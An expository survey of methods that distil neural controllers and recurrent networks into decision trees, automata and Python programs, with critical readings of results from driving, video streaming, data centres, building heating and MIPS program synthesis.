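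Verma and colleagues prove that, averaged over T rounds, the programs' expected cost exceeds that of the best possible program by at most an amount proportional to

σ × √(1/T + ε) + β.

Here ε is the error from each projection, while σ and β measure the noise and bias in the reinforcement-learning updates. More rounds reduce the 1/T part, but with ε = 0.01 the first term never falls below 0.1σ. The projection errors do not accumulate across rounds. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which may not be true of a real driving task.

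The table shows median lap times in seconds over 25 training runs, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs crashed. All PROPEL runs here started from the hand-written controller in the second column.

| Track | Hand-written | Network | NDPS program | PROPEL program | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 84 (24%) | 78 (4%) |
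| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 88 (28%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 111 (40%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crashed (68%) | crashed (68%) | 125 (16%) | crashed (68%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine 2 | 403 (0%) | crashed (92%) | crashed (92%) | 257 (16%) | crashed (92%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER have exactly the same crash rates as the network they copy. PROPEL's programs crash far less often, and they are 6% to 13% faster than NDPS's on the three tracks where both can finish.

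Much of the safety improvement comes from the hand-written controller, which is very slow but never crashes. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, its crash rates on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2 went back up to 68% and 92%. Its programs were still faster than NDPS's on the other three tracks, so alternating the two steps helps with speed.

The same pattern appeared on a pendulum task, where scores closer to zero are better. The network scored −133, the NDPS program −436 and the PROPEL program −188.

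### Do programs generalise better?

The 2018 results suggest that programs generalize to new tracks better than networks do. The PROPEL experiments are less one-sided. They include 20 combinations of a training track and a different test track. In 10 of these, at least half of the PROPEL programs finished a lap. The same was true of the PROPEL trees in 5 combinations and the networks in 2. But in eight of the 20, the networks had been trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine 2, and most of those networks couldn't finish a lap even on their own training track. Excluding those eight, the count is 5 of 12 for the programs and 2 of 12 for the networks.

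In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) asked whether the networks failed because they were networks or because of how they were trained. The researchers suspected that the TORCS programs handled sharper bends simply because they drove more slowly.

They tested this by changing the reward for the network, which is

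β × V × cos θ − |V × sin θ| − V × |d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. If the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to V × (β − |d|). With β = 1, driving faster then pays whenever |d| is below 1, but with β = 0.5 it pays only when |d| is below 0.5. The lower value therefore teaches the network to be more cautious.

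| Trained on | Tested on | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | same track | 62 s | 54 s | 77 s |
| | CG track 2 | 101 s | crashed | 108 s (10 of 13) |
| | E-Road | 112 s | crashed | 114 s (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg | same track | 159 s | 110 s | 144 s |
| | Alpine 2 | 197 s | crashed | 193 s (4 of 4) |
| | Ruudskogen | 200 s | crashed | 166 s (4 of 4) |

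The brackets show how many of the networks that had learned their training track also finished the new one. Most did, and the four trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on every track in their group.

This is good evidence that a network can generalise in TORCS, but training was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. A network that can't finish its training track is easy to discard, but it is harder to know which of the remaining 13 will crash on a new one. Rajabpour and colleagues also took the results for β = 1 from the 2018 paper instead of rerunning them, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison.

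They conjecture that if the search found faster programs, those would stop generalising too. They didn't test this, but the PROPEL results are consistent with it. When trained on Aalborg, the networks had a median lap time of 101 seconds and usually finished one of the four other tracks. The trees had a median of 110 seconds and also finished one, while the programs had a median of 147 seconds and finished three.

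### Giving the network fewer inputs

In the second test, the result depended on the networks' inputs. Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid, and its programs can check only a few facts about its surroundings, such as whether the way ahead is clear. An earlier study trained programs and networks on grids of at most 12 × 12 cells and tested them on 100 × 100 grids. The programs, found by direct search without a teacher, did much better than a network that could see the whole grid.

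Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same few facts as the programs, plus its own last action. The last action helps because the robot's surroundings can look identical whether it is going up or down a staircase. On the large grids, the network scored perfectly on four of five tasks and the programs on two. Both failed almost completely on the fifth. A network given only local information can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size.

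In the third test, getting a car out of a parking space, the programs were state machines that switched between moves such as "forward and left" and "back and right". When the space was tighter than in training, their average success rate fell from 26% to 16%, while the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better tests would require a skill that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to explore. Their example is a maze with few walls to follow. A language model, prompted repeatedly to improve a Python program, wrote a standard shortest-path search that solved every test maze, including those of 100 × 100 cells. A network with memory scored only 0.09 out of 1, even on mazes of the training size.

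But this comparison has the same flaw they found in the earlier work. The Python program reads the complete map of walls and the goal's position, while the network appears to have received only the robot's immediate surroundings and its last action. A fair test would give the map to both or to neither.

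## Trees in place of neural controllers for internet traffic and buildings

Neural networks can also control video players, data-centre traffic and heating systems. A tree can be useful in these jobs even if nobody reads it, because the controller may have to run inside a web page, on a network card or on a cheap device in a building.

### Choosing the quality of the next piece of video

Streaming services cut a video into chunks of a few seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates. A chunk at a higher bitrate looks sharper but takes longer to download. The player keeps downloaded chunks in a buffer, and the picture freezes if the buffer empties. Before each download, the player has to choose a bitrate without knowing how fast the connection will be.

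Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh introduced in 2017, is a neural network that makes this choice. Its 25 inputs include recent download speeds, the amount of video in the buffer and the bitrate of the last chunk. It picks one of six bitrates: 0.3, 0.75, 1.2, 1.85, 2.85 or 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps). Reinforcement learning trained it to maximize a quality score, one version of which is

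score = Σ R_n − 4.3 × (seconds of freezing) − Σ |R_(n+1) − R_n|,

where R_n is the bitrate of chunk n in Mbps. One second of freezing cancels out a whole chunk at the highest quality, and every change of bitrate costs as much as the size of the jump. Suppose four chunks have bitrates of 1.85, 2.85, 2.85 and 1.85, with a freeze of half a second. The score is 9.4 − 2.15 − 2 = 5.25. Four chunks at a steady 1.85 with no freeze score 7.4.

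### From Pensieve to a tree

*PiTree* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) converts Pensieve into a decision tree using DAGGER's loop, run in a simulator that replays recorded connection speeds. CART fits each tree by minimizing the squared difference between the tree's bitrate and Pensieve's. If Pensieve chooses a bitrate of 4.3, a tree that picks 0.3 therefore gets nearly eight times the penalty of one that picks 2.85.

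A second system, Metis, adds VIPER's weights, which are large when, for example, the buffer is almost empty. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) start with a tree of up to about 1,000 leaves and prune it to 200 by removing branches that reduce the error too little to justify their size. Fitting the tree takes less than 40 seconds.

PiTree's 100-leaf tree kept 97% of Pensieve's score on average, across three versions of the score and three collections of recorded connections. Metis's 200-leaf tree lost less than 0.6%, which is small compared with the 14% that Pensieve gained over earlier methods. But the Metis tree had lower fidelity, choosing the same bitrate as Pensieve 84.3% of the time, while the PiTree tree did so about 90% of the time, apparently on its training data.

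The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that VIPER's weights explain the better score. However, Meng and colleagues also compared Metis trees with and without the weights. The weights raised the score on 73% of the recorded connections, and the median gain was 1.5%.

### Smaller pages and faster decisions

The trees need far fewer computing resources than the network. The table combines measurements from both projects, with Pensieve and the trees running in a web browser.

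| | Pensieve | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the web page (381 KB without either) | 1,750 KB | 383 KB (100 leaves) |
| Extra loading time at 1.2 Mbps | 9.36 s | 0.06 s (200 leaves) |
| Time per decision | about 1 s | under 0.001 s |

The Metis tree also cut the extra memory by a factor of 4 on average and 6.6 at the peak. Part of the saving in page size may come from not loading TensorFlow.js, a general library for running neural networks that the page with Pensieve uses. A version of Pensieve written without the library might be a good deal smaller.

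Another way to spare the viewer's device is to run the network on the provider's servers. In the PiTree tests, one processor core could handle between 20 and 1,000 decisions per second, depending on the set-up. Meng and colleagues estimate that YouTube has about 40 million viewers at any moment. If each viewer needs one decision every four seconds, the servers must make 10 million decisions a second, which would take between 10,000 and 500,000 cores. At the price they quote, $0.188 an hour for a machine with four cores, this would cost between $340,000 and $17 million a month. They call this an extreme case, but running a tree inside the player avoids the server cost.

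A tree can outperform the network it was extracted from because it is faster. AuTO is a neural system that sets the priority, speed limit and route of data transfers between servers in a data centre. Its network takes 62 milliseconds per decision, and many short transfers finish before then, so AuTO handles them with simpler rules. A 2,000-leaf tree from Metis takes about 2.3 milliseconds. When the tree does the same job as the network, performance drops by up to 2%. But the tree is fast enough to schedule shorter transfers individually too, so on one workload it covered 33% more transfers and 46% more data. When it scheduled these as well, the average completion time was 1.5% shorter than with the original AuTO on one workload and 4.4% shorter on the other.

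Meng and colleagues also wrote the tree as about 1,000 lines of code for a programmable network card, where a decision took 9.37 microseconds. They say the neural network itself could hardly run on such a card, because it needs complicated operations such as floating-point arithmetic.

### What engineers found by reading the tree

The top two layers of the Pensieve tree test only the bitrate of the last chunk. This surprised Meng and colleagues, because existing hand-written methods rely on the buffer and the connection speed. They used the finding to redesign Pensieve, connecting the last bitrate directly to the network's output layer. After retraining, the new network scored 5.1% higher on average on test connections. Here the tree helped explain a network that stays in use. Its fidelity of 84.3% was good enough for this, because the engineers could test the new network directly.

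They also studied a fault in Pensieve, which hardly ever picks 1.2 or 2.85 Mbps. On a steady 3 Mbps connection, 2.85 is the best choice for every chunk, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1.85 and 4.3. Each switch loses 2.45 points, almost as much as a chunk at 2.85 earns. The tree copied this behaviour faithfully.

The tree made the fault easier to correct, though it wasn't needed to find it. Other researchers had already reported the fault, and a simple count of the network's choices reveals it. Repairing the network would mean changing the reward and retraining for hours or days, with no assurance that it would learn to use the missing bitrates. Meng and colleagues instead duplicated the rare examples in the tree's training data until each missing bitrate made up about 1% of the data, then refitted the tree. The corrected tree scored about 1% higher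 on average than the original network. This repair changes the training data rather than a particular rule, and unlike the repairs to the toy Pong tree, it comes with no proof that the fault is gone.

### A heating controller with two firm rules

Building controllers have more time to decide than internet traffic controllers, but their mistakes affect the people inside. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, extracted trees that choose a building's heating and cooling settings every 15 minutes. Their teacher combines a neural network that predicts the room temperature with a search that tries 1,000 random plans and carries out the first step of the best one, instead of using a policy network. Because the search is random, the teacher's choices varied widely under identical conditions, with heating settings of 15°C and 22°C each chosen more than 10% of the time.

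An and colleagues built the training data by adding a little noise to real weather and occupancy records. For each set of conditions, they ran the teacher many times and kept its most frequent output. They then used CART to fit a tree to these outputs. About 100 examples, which take 28 minutes to generate, were enough for good control. Sampling every combination of conditions evenly would have taken about 444 hours.

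The trees they verified are large, with 1,199 nodes for Pittsburgh and 3,291 for Tucson. Each had to satisfy two rules:

- If the room is too warm, the setting must be below the current room temperature.
- If the room is too cold, the setting must be above it.

A program traces the path to each leaf, works out which room temperatures the leaf covers, and compares them with the leaf's setting. The Pittsburgh tree passed. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the program changed their settings to the middle of the comfort range. The check has to include leaves whose temperature range crosses the comfort limit. The printed algorithm seems to skip them, although the text describes a broader check.

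These rules guarantee the setting, but whether the room warms up depends on the equipment and the weather. For rooms that are already comfortable, the evidence is only statistical. The learned temperature model predicts that about 95% of them will still be comfortable one step later. An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps, but if each step had an independent 95% chance of keeping a room comfortable, the chance of it staying comfortable for 20 steps, or five hours, would be only 36%.

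All the performance tests simulated one five-zone building in January. Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 149.6 kilowatt-hours a month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 in Tucson, while the best earlier learning method saved 129.6 and 32.5. An and colleagues report a 68.4% increase in savings, roughly the average of the increases in Pittsburgh (15%) and Tucson (121%). The total savings for the two cities increased by 37%. Keeping the most frequent answer probably helped, since it removes much of the teacher's randomness.

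A tree takes 0.19 milliseconds per decision, while the two learning methods it was compared with take 213 and 326 milliseconds. Since a decision is needed only every 15 minutes, the speed matters mainly because the tree could run on a much cheaper device than the powerful desktop computer used for the slower methods.

### Use outside simulation

The Pensieve results come from real browsers on emulated connections, and the AuTO results from a test bed with 16 servers. *Practically Deploying Heavyweight Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms With Teacher-Student Learning* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) tested PiTree by streaming video over two broadband routes and a 4G network in China for more than 50 hours. The tree's median score was at least 98% of its teacher's on every network and with every version of the score. But the video was streamed to only one laptop, and the teacher in the reported results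 was RobustMPC, a conventional optimizer rather than a neural network. The paper leaves large-scale deployment to future work.

Facebook took a similar approach for its web video platform. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a network for choosing bitrates that engineers translated into a linear formula for mass deployment, because a formula is easier to understand and maintain. The player computes a target bitrate with the formula and picks the highest available bitrate below it. The formula is even simpler than a tree, but training a linear policy directly gave worse results than the existing hand-written methods. This fits Meng and colleagues' explanation of their own results. They think networks are useful for such tasks mainly because they are easy to train, and that the policies need not be so complicated.

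In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) converted into trees a neural network that prevents traffic jams in data centres by controlling how fast computers send data. They did this because network cards have to decide within microseconds and could not run the original neural network. The trees decide 500 times faster, with what the researchers call a negligible effect on quality, and have run on network cards in a live cluster at NVIDIA. They appear to be a boosted ensemble rather than a single tree, so they are probably not easy to read.

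More recent work covers other infrastructure, but with less evidence of use. *LC-Opt* (2025) extracts trees for liquid cooling in a simulated data centre, and the tree for one group of controls earned slightly less reward than its network. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) extract a tree from a network that reroutes electricity by changing the connections in a power grid. They present the tree as suitable for real-time deployment, not as already in operation. It usually picks the network's first choice and almost always one of its top few. But the network relies mostly on how heavily loaded the lines are, while the tree relies mostly on how the grid is currently connected, so the two could choose different actions on a grid with a different layout. Dmitruka and Freivalds list generalization to other layouts among the risks.

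There is little documented production use, although companies may run such trees without publishing anything about them. The Metis paper attributes the slow adoption of neural controllers to operators' fear of systems they can't understand, debug or adjust. A tree is easier to understand, debug and adjust, but operators would still need to know how it performs under conditions missing from its training data. Meng and colleagues suggest testing that in production. They also say that ordinary trees can't faithfully copy a recurrent network, because its decisions depend on an internal memory that the tree doesn't have.

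## MIPS: from a recurrent network to a Python program

Unlike an ordinary tree, a program can have a memory, so it can replace a recurrent network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a white-box method that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS starts from the same idea as earlier work that turned such networks into finite-state machines.

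### Hidden states and machine states

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it carries from one step to the next. At step i it computes

h_i = f(h_(i−1), x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the current input, h_i the new hidden state and y_i the output. The functions f and g stay the same at every step.

A finite-state machine works the same way, except that its memory can only be in one of a fixed number of states. Take a machine that accepts a string of 0s and 1s unless it contains three 0s in a row. It needs four states:

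| State | After a 0, go to | After a 1, go to | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no 0 just before | B | A | yes |
| B: one 0 just before | C | A | yes |
| C: two 0s just before | D | A | yes |
| D: three 0s in a row have occurred | D | D | no |

On the string 10010, the machine starts in A and moves through A, B, C and A to B, so it accepts the string. A machine of this type, which only accepts or rejects strings, is a deterministic finite automaton, or automaton for short.

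### Cutting the hidden state into boxes

A network trained on such strings has no list of states, but its hidden states tend to form clusters, and each cluster may correspond to a state of an automaton. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this to extract automata:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden states into boxes.
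2. Start from the network's initial hidden state and feed it each possible symbol. Every box that the network enters for the first time becomes a state of the automaton. If it enters a box it has visited before, just record the transition.
3. Repeat from each new box until no new ones appear. A state accepts if the network's output unit is above 0.5 there.
4. Merge states that behave identically, using a standard algorithm.

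In a small example with two hidden units and q = 3, the search visits six of the nine boxes and produces a machine for the "no three 0s" rule.

Many different hidden states can fall into the same box, and the method follows only the first one it reaches. If the others behave differently, the automaton is wrong about them. A finer grid separates them but tends to produce more states. Omlin and Giles therefore start with q = 2, increase it gradually, and keep the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly.

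They tested this on a randomly generated automaton with ten states. For each size of training set, they trained 25 networks with eight hidden units, then measured the error on random strings of 1,000 symbols. An automaton is "consistent" if it classifies all the training strings correctly.

| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automata | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
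| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

With 1,000 training strings, the automata made about 200 times fewer errors than the networks they were extracted from. This is probably because the networks' hidden states become less stable as a string gets longer, and eventually one ends up in the wrong cluster. On strings of up to 15 symbols, the same networks were wrong only 0.84% of the time. An automaton is always in exactly one of its states, so it can't drift. This advantage doesn't help much if the network learned the wrong rule, as the last row shows.

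The number of boxes is q to the power of the number of hidden units, so it grows quickly as units are added. Eight units with q = 3 give 6,561 boxes, and 100 units with q = 2 give about 10^30. The search doesn't visit every box, but it may still visit far too many. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004) points out that the usual remedies, limiting the number of clusters or the search, may lower fidelity.

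### Learning an automaton by asking questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, instead of a fixed grid. L* learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the teacher accepts a particular string. An equivalence query proposes an automaton and asks for a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

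For the "no three 0s" rule, L* first finds that the teacher accepts the empty string, "0" and "1", so it proposes a machine with one state that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "000". L* then looks for an ending that separates two beginnings. The teacher accepts the empty string followed by "00" but rejects "0" followed by "00", so the machine must be in different states after reading nothing and after reading a 0. Further queries separate "00" and "000" in the same way, and L* arrives at the four states in the table.

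You can answer a membership query by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states, much as Omlin and Giles did, but starting with all hidden states in a single region. They explore the two automata in parallel, and when the two disagree about a string, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the automaton from L* is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains hidden states that behave differently, so the method splits that region. The first split is deliberately aggressive and can create about a thousand regions, but each later split adds only one.

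The process stops when the two automata agree. Both could still be wrong in the same way, so agreement doesn't prove that the extracted automaton matches the network. But every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so the extracted automaton contains only states that the network's behavior requires.

The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. In 36 cases, the method finished with an automaton for exactly the language the network was meant to learn. They also ran Omlin and Giles's method with q = 2 on their networks for up to 1,000 seconds. It didn't finish, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

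### Errors behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Testing random strings for 400 seconds turned up no new counterexample.

The perfect score was possible because the test strings were of the same kind as the training strings. In both sets, the invalid examples were valid addresses with a few characters added, removed, changed or moved. A network can learn to detect such edits without learning what an address is.

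The extracted automaton was useless as a replacement for the network. It had grown to 134 states when time ran out, and it did barely better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned, and they call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

In another experiment, the network had to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. Here too it scored 100% on the training and test sets. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed an automaton for exactly the right language. Another 85 seconds of searching showed that the network accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the method rejected the automaton. When time ran out, the final automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and at least 99.9% of random ones.

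The 118-state automaton explains the network better, but the small automaton that the method discarded is a much better replacement for the network because it does the job correctly. This is a stark example of Zhou's conflict between fidelity and accuracy. But you could only know to stop after 9.5 seconds if you already knew the right answer or had some reason to prefer the simpler automaton, as Omlin and Giles did.

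Some tasks, such as checking whether parentheses balance, are beyond any finite automaton, because the number of open parentheses it would have to count has no upper limit. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from a network trained on this task, each new automaton handled one more level of nesting than the last, up to a depth of eight. The next counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. A program needs only one integer variable to keep the count.

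### The smallest network that does the job

MIPS extracts programs with variables of this kind, holding either bits or whole numbers. It first trains a recurrent network that is as small as possible, on the assumption that a small network will be easier to convert. Here f and g are themselves small networks, and the search covers five settings: the number of hidden-state values, and the width and depth of each of f and g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations by simplicity, putting shallow networks first, then those with few hidden values, then those with narrow layers.

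For each combination it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starting weights. It moves through the list of combinations in jumps until one network gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right, then searches backwards for the simplest combination that still works.

The resulting networks are tiny. Of the 62 tasks that Michaud and colleagues used, 16 needed one hidden value, and the most demanding needed 81. The sizes often match what the task requires. For example, a network has to hold k + 1 numbers to output the number it read k steps ago, and the smallest successful networks for this task had k + 1 hidden values.

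### Choosing better coordinates

Even a small trained network has weights that look random, partly because the same computation can be written in many ways. If you double a hidden value and halve every weight that reads it, the outputs don't change. More generally, suppose the hidden state follows the linear rule

h_new = W·h + V·x + b,

and the output part reads it through weights U. For any matrix A that can be inverted, the network behaves identically if h is replaced with A·h, W with A·W·A⁻¹, V with A·V, b with A·b, and U with U·A⁻¹. Training ends up with one of these versions more or less by accident. MIPS uses the freedom to choose A to look for a simpler one.

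To simplify the network, MIPS mainly tries to make the hidden values affect each other as little as possible. Ideally, each would depend only on its own previous value and the input, but a network that stores its last few inputs has to move each stored number along to the next place. MIPS therefore uses the Jordan normal form, a slightly looser arrangement that allows one value to pass to the next. Other steps simplify how the inputs enter the hidden state and remove unnecessary constants. Finally, MIPS rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

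These steps can make the extracted program much simpler. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the program extracted without them has five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483. It updates one of them by subtracting three variables from another, then adding the input and 480. With the simplified weights, the program keeps the last five numbers in five variables, moves each along one place at every step, and adds them up.

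### From hidden states to whole numbers

MIPS next runs the network on its training examples and collects the hidden states. If the inputs are bits and the network runs for ten steps, it can read at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different sequences, so it can reach at most 2,046 hidden states after the initial one. Many of these are nearly identical and can be grouped into clusters. A network that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s needs only two clusters.

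If the clusters look like combinations of bits, MIPS must match each cluster to a combination. It tries every possible matching and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Two bits give four clusters, which can be labeled in 4! = 24 ways. Three bits give 40,320 ways and four bits about 21 trillion, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical.

For whole numbers, MIPS looks for evenly spaced values. Suppose a network has one hidden value, and it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The steps are:

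1. Take the gaps between neighbours: 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5.
2. Find the largest number that divides all the gaps, which is 1.5.
3. Write each value as 1.5 × k + 0.2. Solving for k gives 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The number 3 is missing because 4.7 never occurred in the examples, but its place is clear from the spacing. The offset of 0.2 is partly a matter of choice. With an offset of 1.7, the same values would become 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the program could correct for the shift later.

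Such choices make some of the code unlike what a person would normally write. The program for a running total is correct, but it sets a variable to 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable.

Noise in real hidden states can ruin the second step. Suppose two gaps that should be 1.5 and 3.0 come out as 1.48 and 3.03. The standard way to find a common divisor is to divide the larger number by the smaller and continue with the remainder. Here 3.03 = 2 × 1.48 + 0.07. If the method counts 0.07 as zero, it gets a spacing of 1.48, which is close to the true 1.5. If it instead continues with 1.48 = 21 × 0.07 + 0.01, it ends with a meaningless spacing of 0.01. MIPS tries many thresholds for what counts as zero and keeps the result that describes the data most briefly. When the hidden state has several values, it applies the same idea to areas and volumes instead of gaps.

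### From tables to formulas

Once every hidden state is a set of bits or whole numbers, f and g are lookup tables. MIPS then looks for a short formula that reproduces each table.

A formula always exists for bits, because you can list every row of the table that gives "true" and join them with "or". If only the number of true inputs matters, MIPS also writes the formula as a condition on their sum and picks the shortest version. The result isn't always elegant. The program for the "and" of two bits stores two bits where none is needed, and one of its formulas has six clauses.

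For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it searches all formulas of up to six symbols, built from the variables and operations such as addition, multiplication, absolute value and remainder. It accepts the first formula that matches the table on 100 data points. It then inserts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

Binary addition is the best example. The network reads two binary numbers one pair of bits at a time, lowest bit first. Its hidden states form four clusters, which means two bits. One is the output bit and the other is the carry, as in addition by hand. With clearer variable names, the loop that MIPS extracted is:

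```
carry = 0
for each pair of bits p, q:
    output = carry xor p xor q
    carry = 1 if carry + p + q > 1, otherwise 0
```

"Xor" of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. In binary, 3 is 11 and 1 is 01, so the program calculates 3 + 1 like this:

| Step | Bit of 3 | Bit of 1 | Carry in | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
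| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 0, lowest bit first, which is 100 in binary, or 4. This procedure is the ripple-carry adder found in textbooks on digital circuits, which the network learned only from examples of sums.

### How many tasks it solved

Michaud and colleagues created 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into another list. MIPS extracted a 100% accurate program for 32 of them. The researchers had already removed every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so for the other 30, a network had learned the task but the extraction failed.

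Many of the 32 solved tasks are also similar. Thirteen only require returning the current number or an earlier one, or adding up the last two to seven numbers. MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7. It also failed on balanced parentheses, although its programs, unlike automata, can keep the counter this task needs.

For comparison, they gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, which writes code without any network to copy. It solved 30:

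| | GPT-4 Turbo solved it | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved it | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

The comparison dates from January 2024, and Michaud and colleagues kept it unchanged in the journal version that December, so we can infer little from it about how current language models would do.

The comparison was uneven in 2024 too. For each task, GPT-4 Turbo saw one input list and one output list of ten numbers, and had three attempts to write a program. The networks trained for at least 10,000 steps, with 4,096 examples in each. Luck must also have mattered, because the language model could add up the last four, five, six or seven numbers but not the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could solve tasks that a language model couldn't, and the 13 tasks show that at the time it could. They don't claim that MIPS is better than a language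 model.

The more interesting comparison for extraction would be with a program search that works directly from the examples. MIPS already does this kind of search by brute force, but on one small table at a time. A direct search would have to find the whole program at once, with no information about what to store between steps. The network's main contribution is to provide that information in its hidden states, but the experiments don't measure how much this helps.

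### Where the conversion breaks down

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures, one of which is noise. For the task of computing |current number| − |previous number|, the hidden states lie close to a regular grid, but a few entries in the lookup table come out as the wrong whole number. A person could still guess the formula from the table, but MIPS accepts only a formula that fits perfectly, so one wrong entry makes it reject the right answer. The researchers suggest extracting the formula from examples with a smaller range of numbers, where the grid is cleaner.

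The other reason is that some networks store quantities that aren't whole numbers. This happened in the tasks where the network must output the number that has occurred most often so far. For example, a network might store the share of 1s it has read. After a few steps this might be 1/2, 2/3 or 3/5, and the widest spacing that fits all three is 1/30. The spacing gets finer as the network reads more numbers, until it is useless. Programs with decimal variables could handle such networks, but MIPS can't write such programs yet.

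The second problem seems deeper, because better training might clean up a noisy grid, but a network that computes with continuous quantities was never close to a finite-state machine. Michaud and colleagues also list other network designs, including transformers, among the next steps.

### Proving that the adder is correct

For the binary adder, they also proved the program correct. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a language in which you can state what a program should do and have a theorem prover check it. They had to add an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop runs. This one gives the current carry based on the bits and output at the previous position. For example, if the two bits there were 1 and 0 and the output was 0, a carry must have come in, so one must also go out.

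Dafny confirmed that the program gives the same result as ordinary addition for every pair of ten-bit numbers. The proof covers only that length, although the preprint's main text claims the result for any binary numbers. Both the program and Dafny's ten-bit addition drop any carry out of the tenth position, so both compute 1,023 + 1 as 0.

There are 2^20 pairs of ten-bit numbers, or about a million, so a computer could have tried them all. The proof is more valuable as a demonstration, because the same reasoning about carries works for thousand-bit numbers, where trying every pair is infeasible.

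### The hope for provably safe systems

Michaud and colleagues' larger aim is to help develop provably safe AI systems, a goal they take from a 2023 paper by Omohundro and their co-author Tegmark. In the journal version, they argue that without a formal proof nobody can be certain that an AI model does what it is meant to do. They propose turning models into programs and proving properties of those programs.

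The plan is attractive because nobody has to trust the network. If the program replaces the network and has its own proof, it doesn't matter how the network was trained or whether the program copies it faithfully. A network that learned to accept "25.net" would lead to a program that fails its proof, and the developers could discard that network and train another.

Michaud and colleagues mention the common objections that neural networks are too messy to verify and that converting powerful ones into verifiable code would take too much human labor. MIPS partly answers the second objection because it works without human inspection. But the Dafny proof was done manually, and they say this step should ideally be automated too.

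Their results do little to answer the first objection. MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks even though it had searched for the smallest networks that could learn them. All the tasks have short exact solutions, since the researchers thought of the solution first. Many tasks people use large networks for, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence, have no known short program. Even when a simple task has a short program, a network can learn something far more complicated, as the email network did. Choosing the smallest network that works may reduce that risk, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test this.

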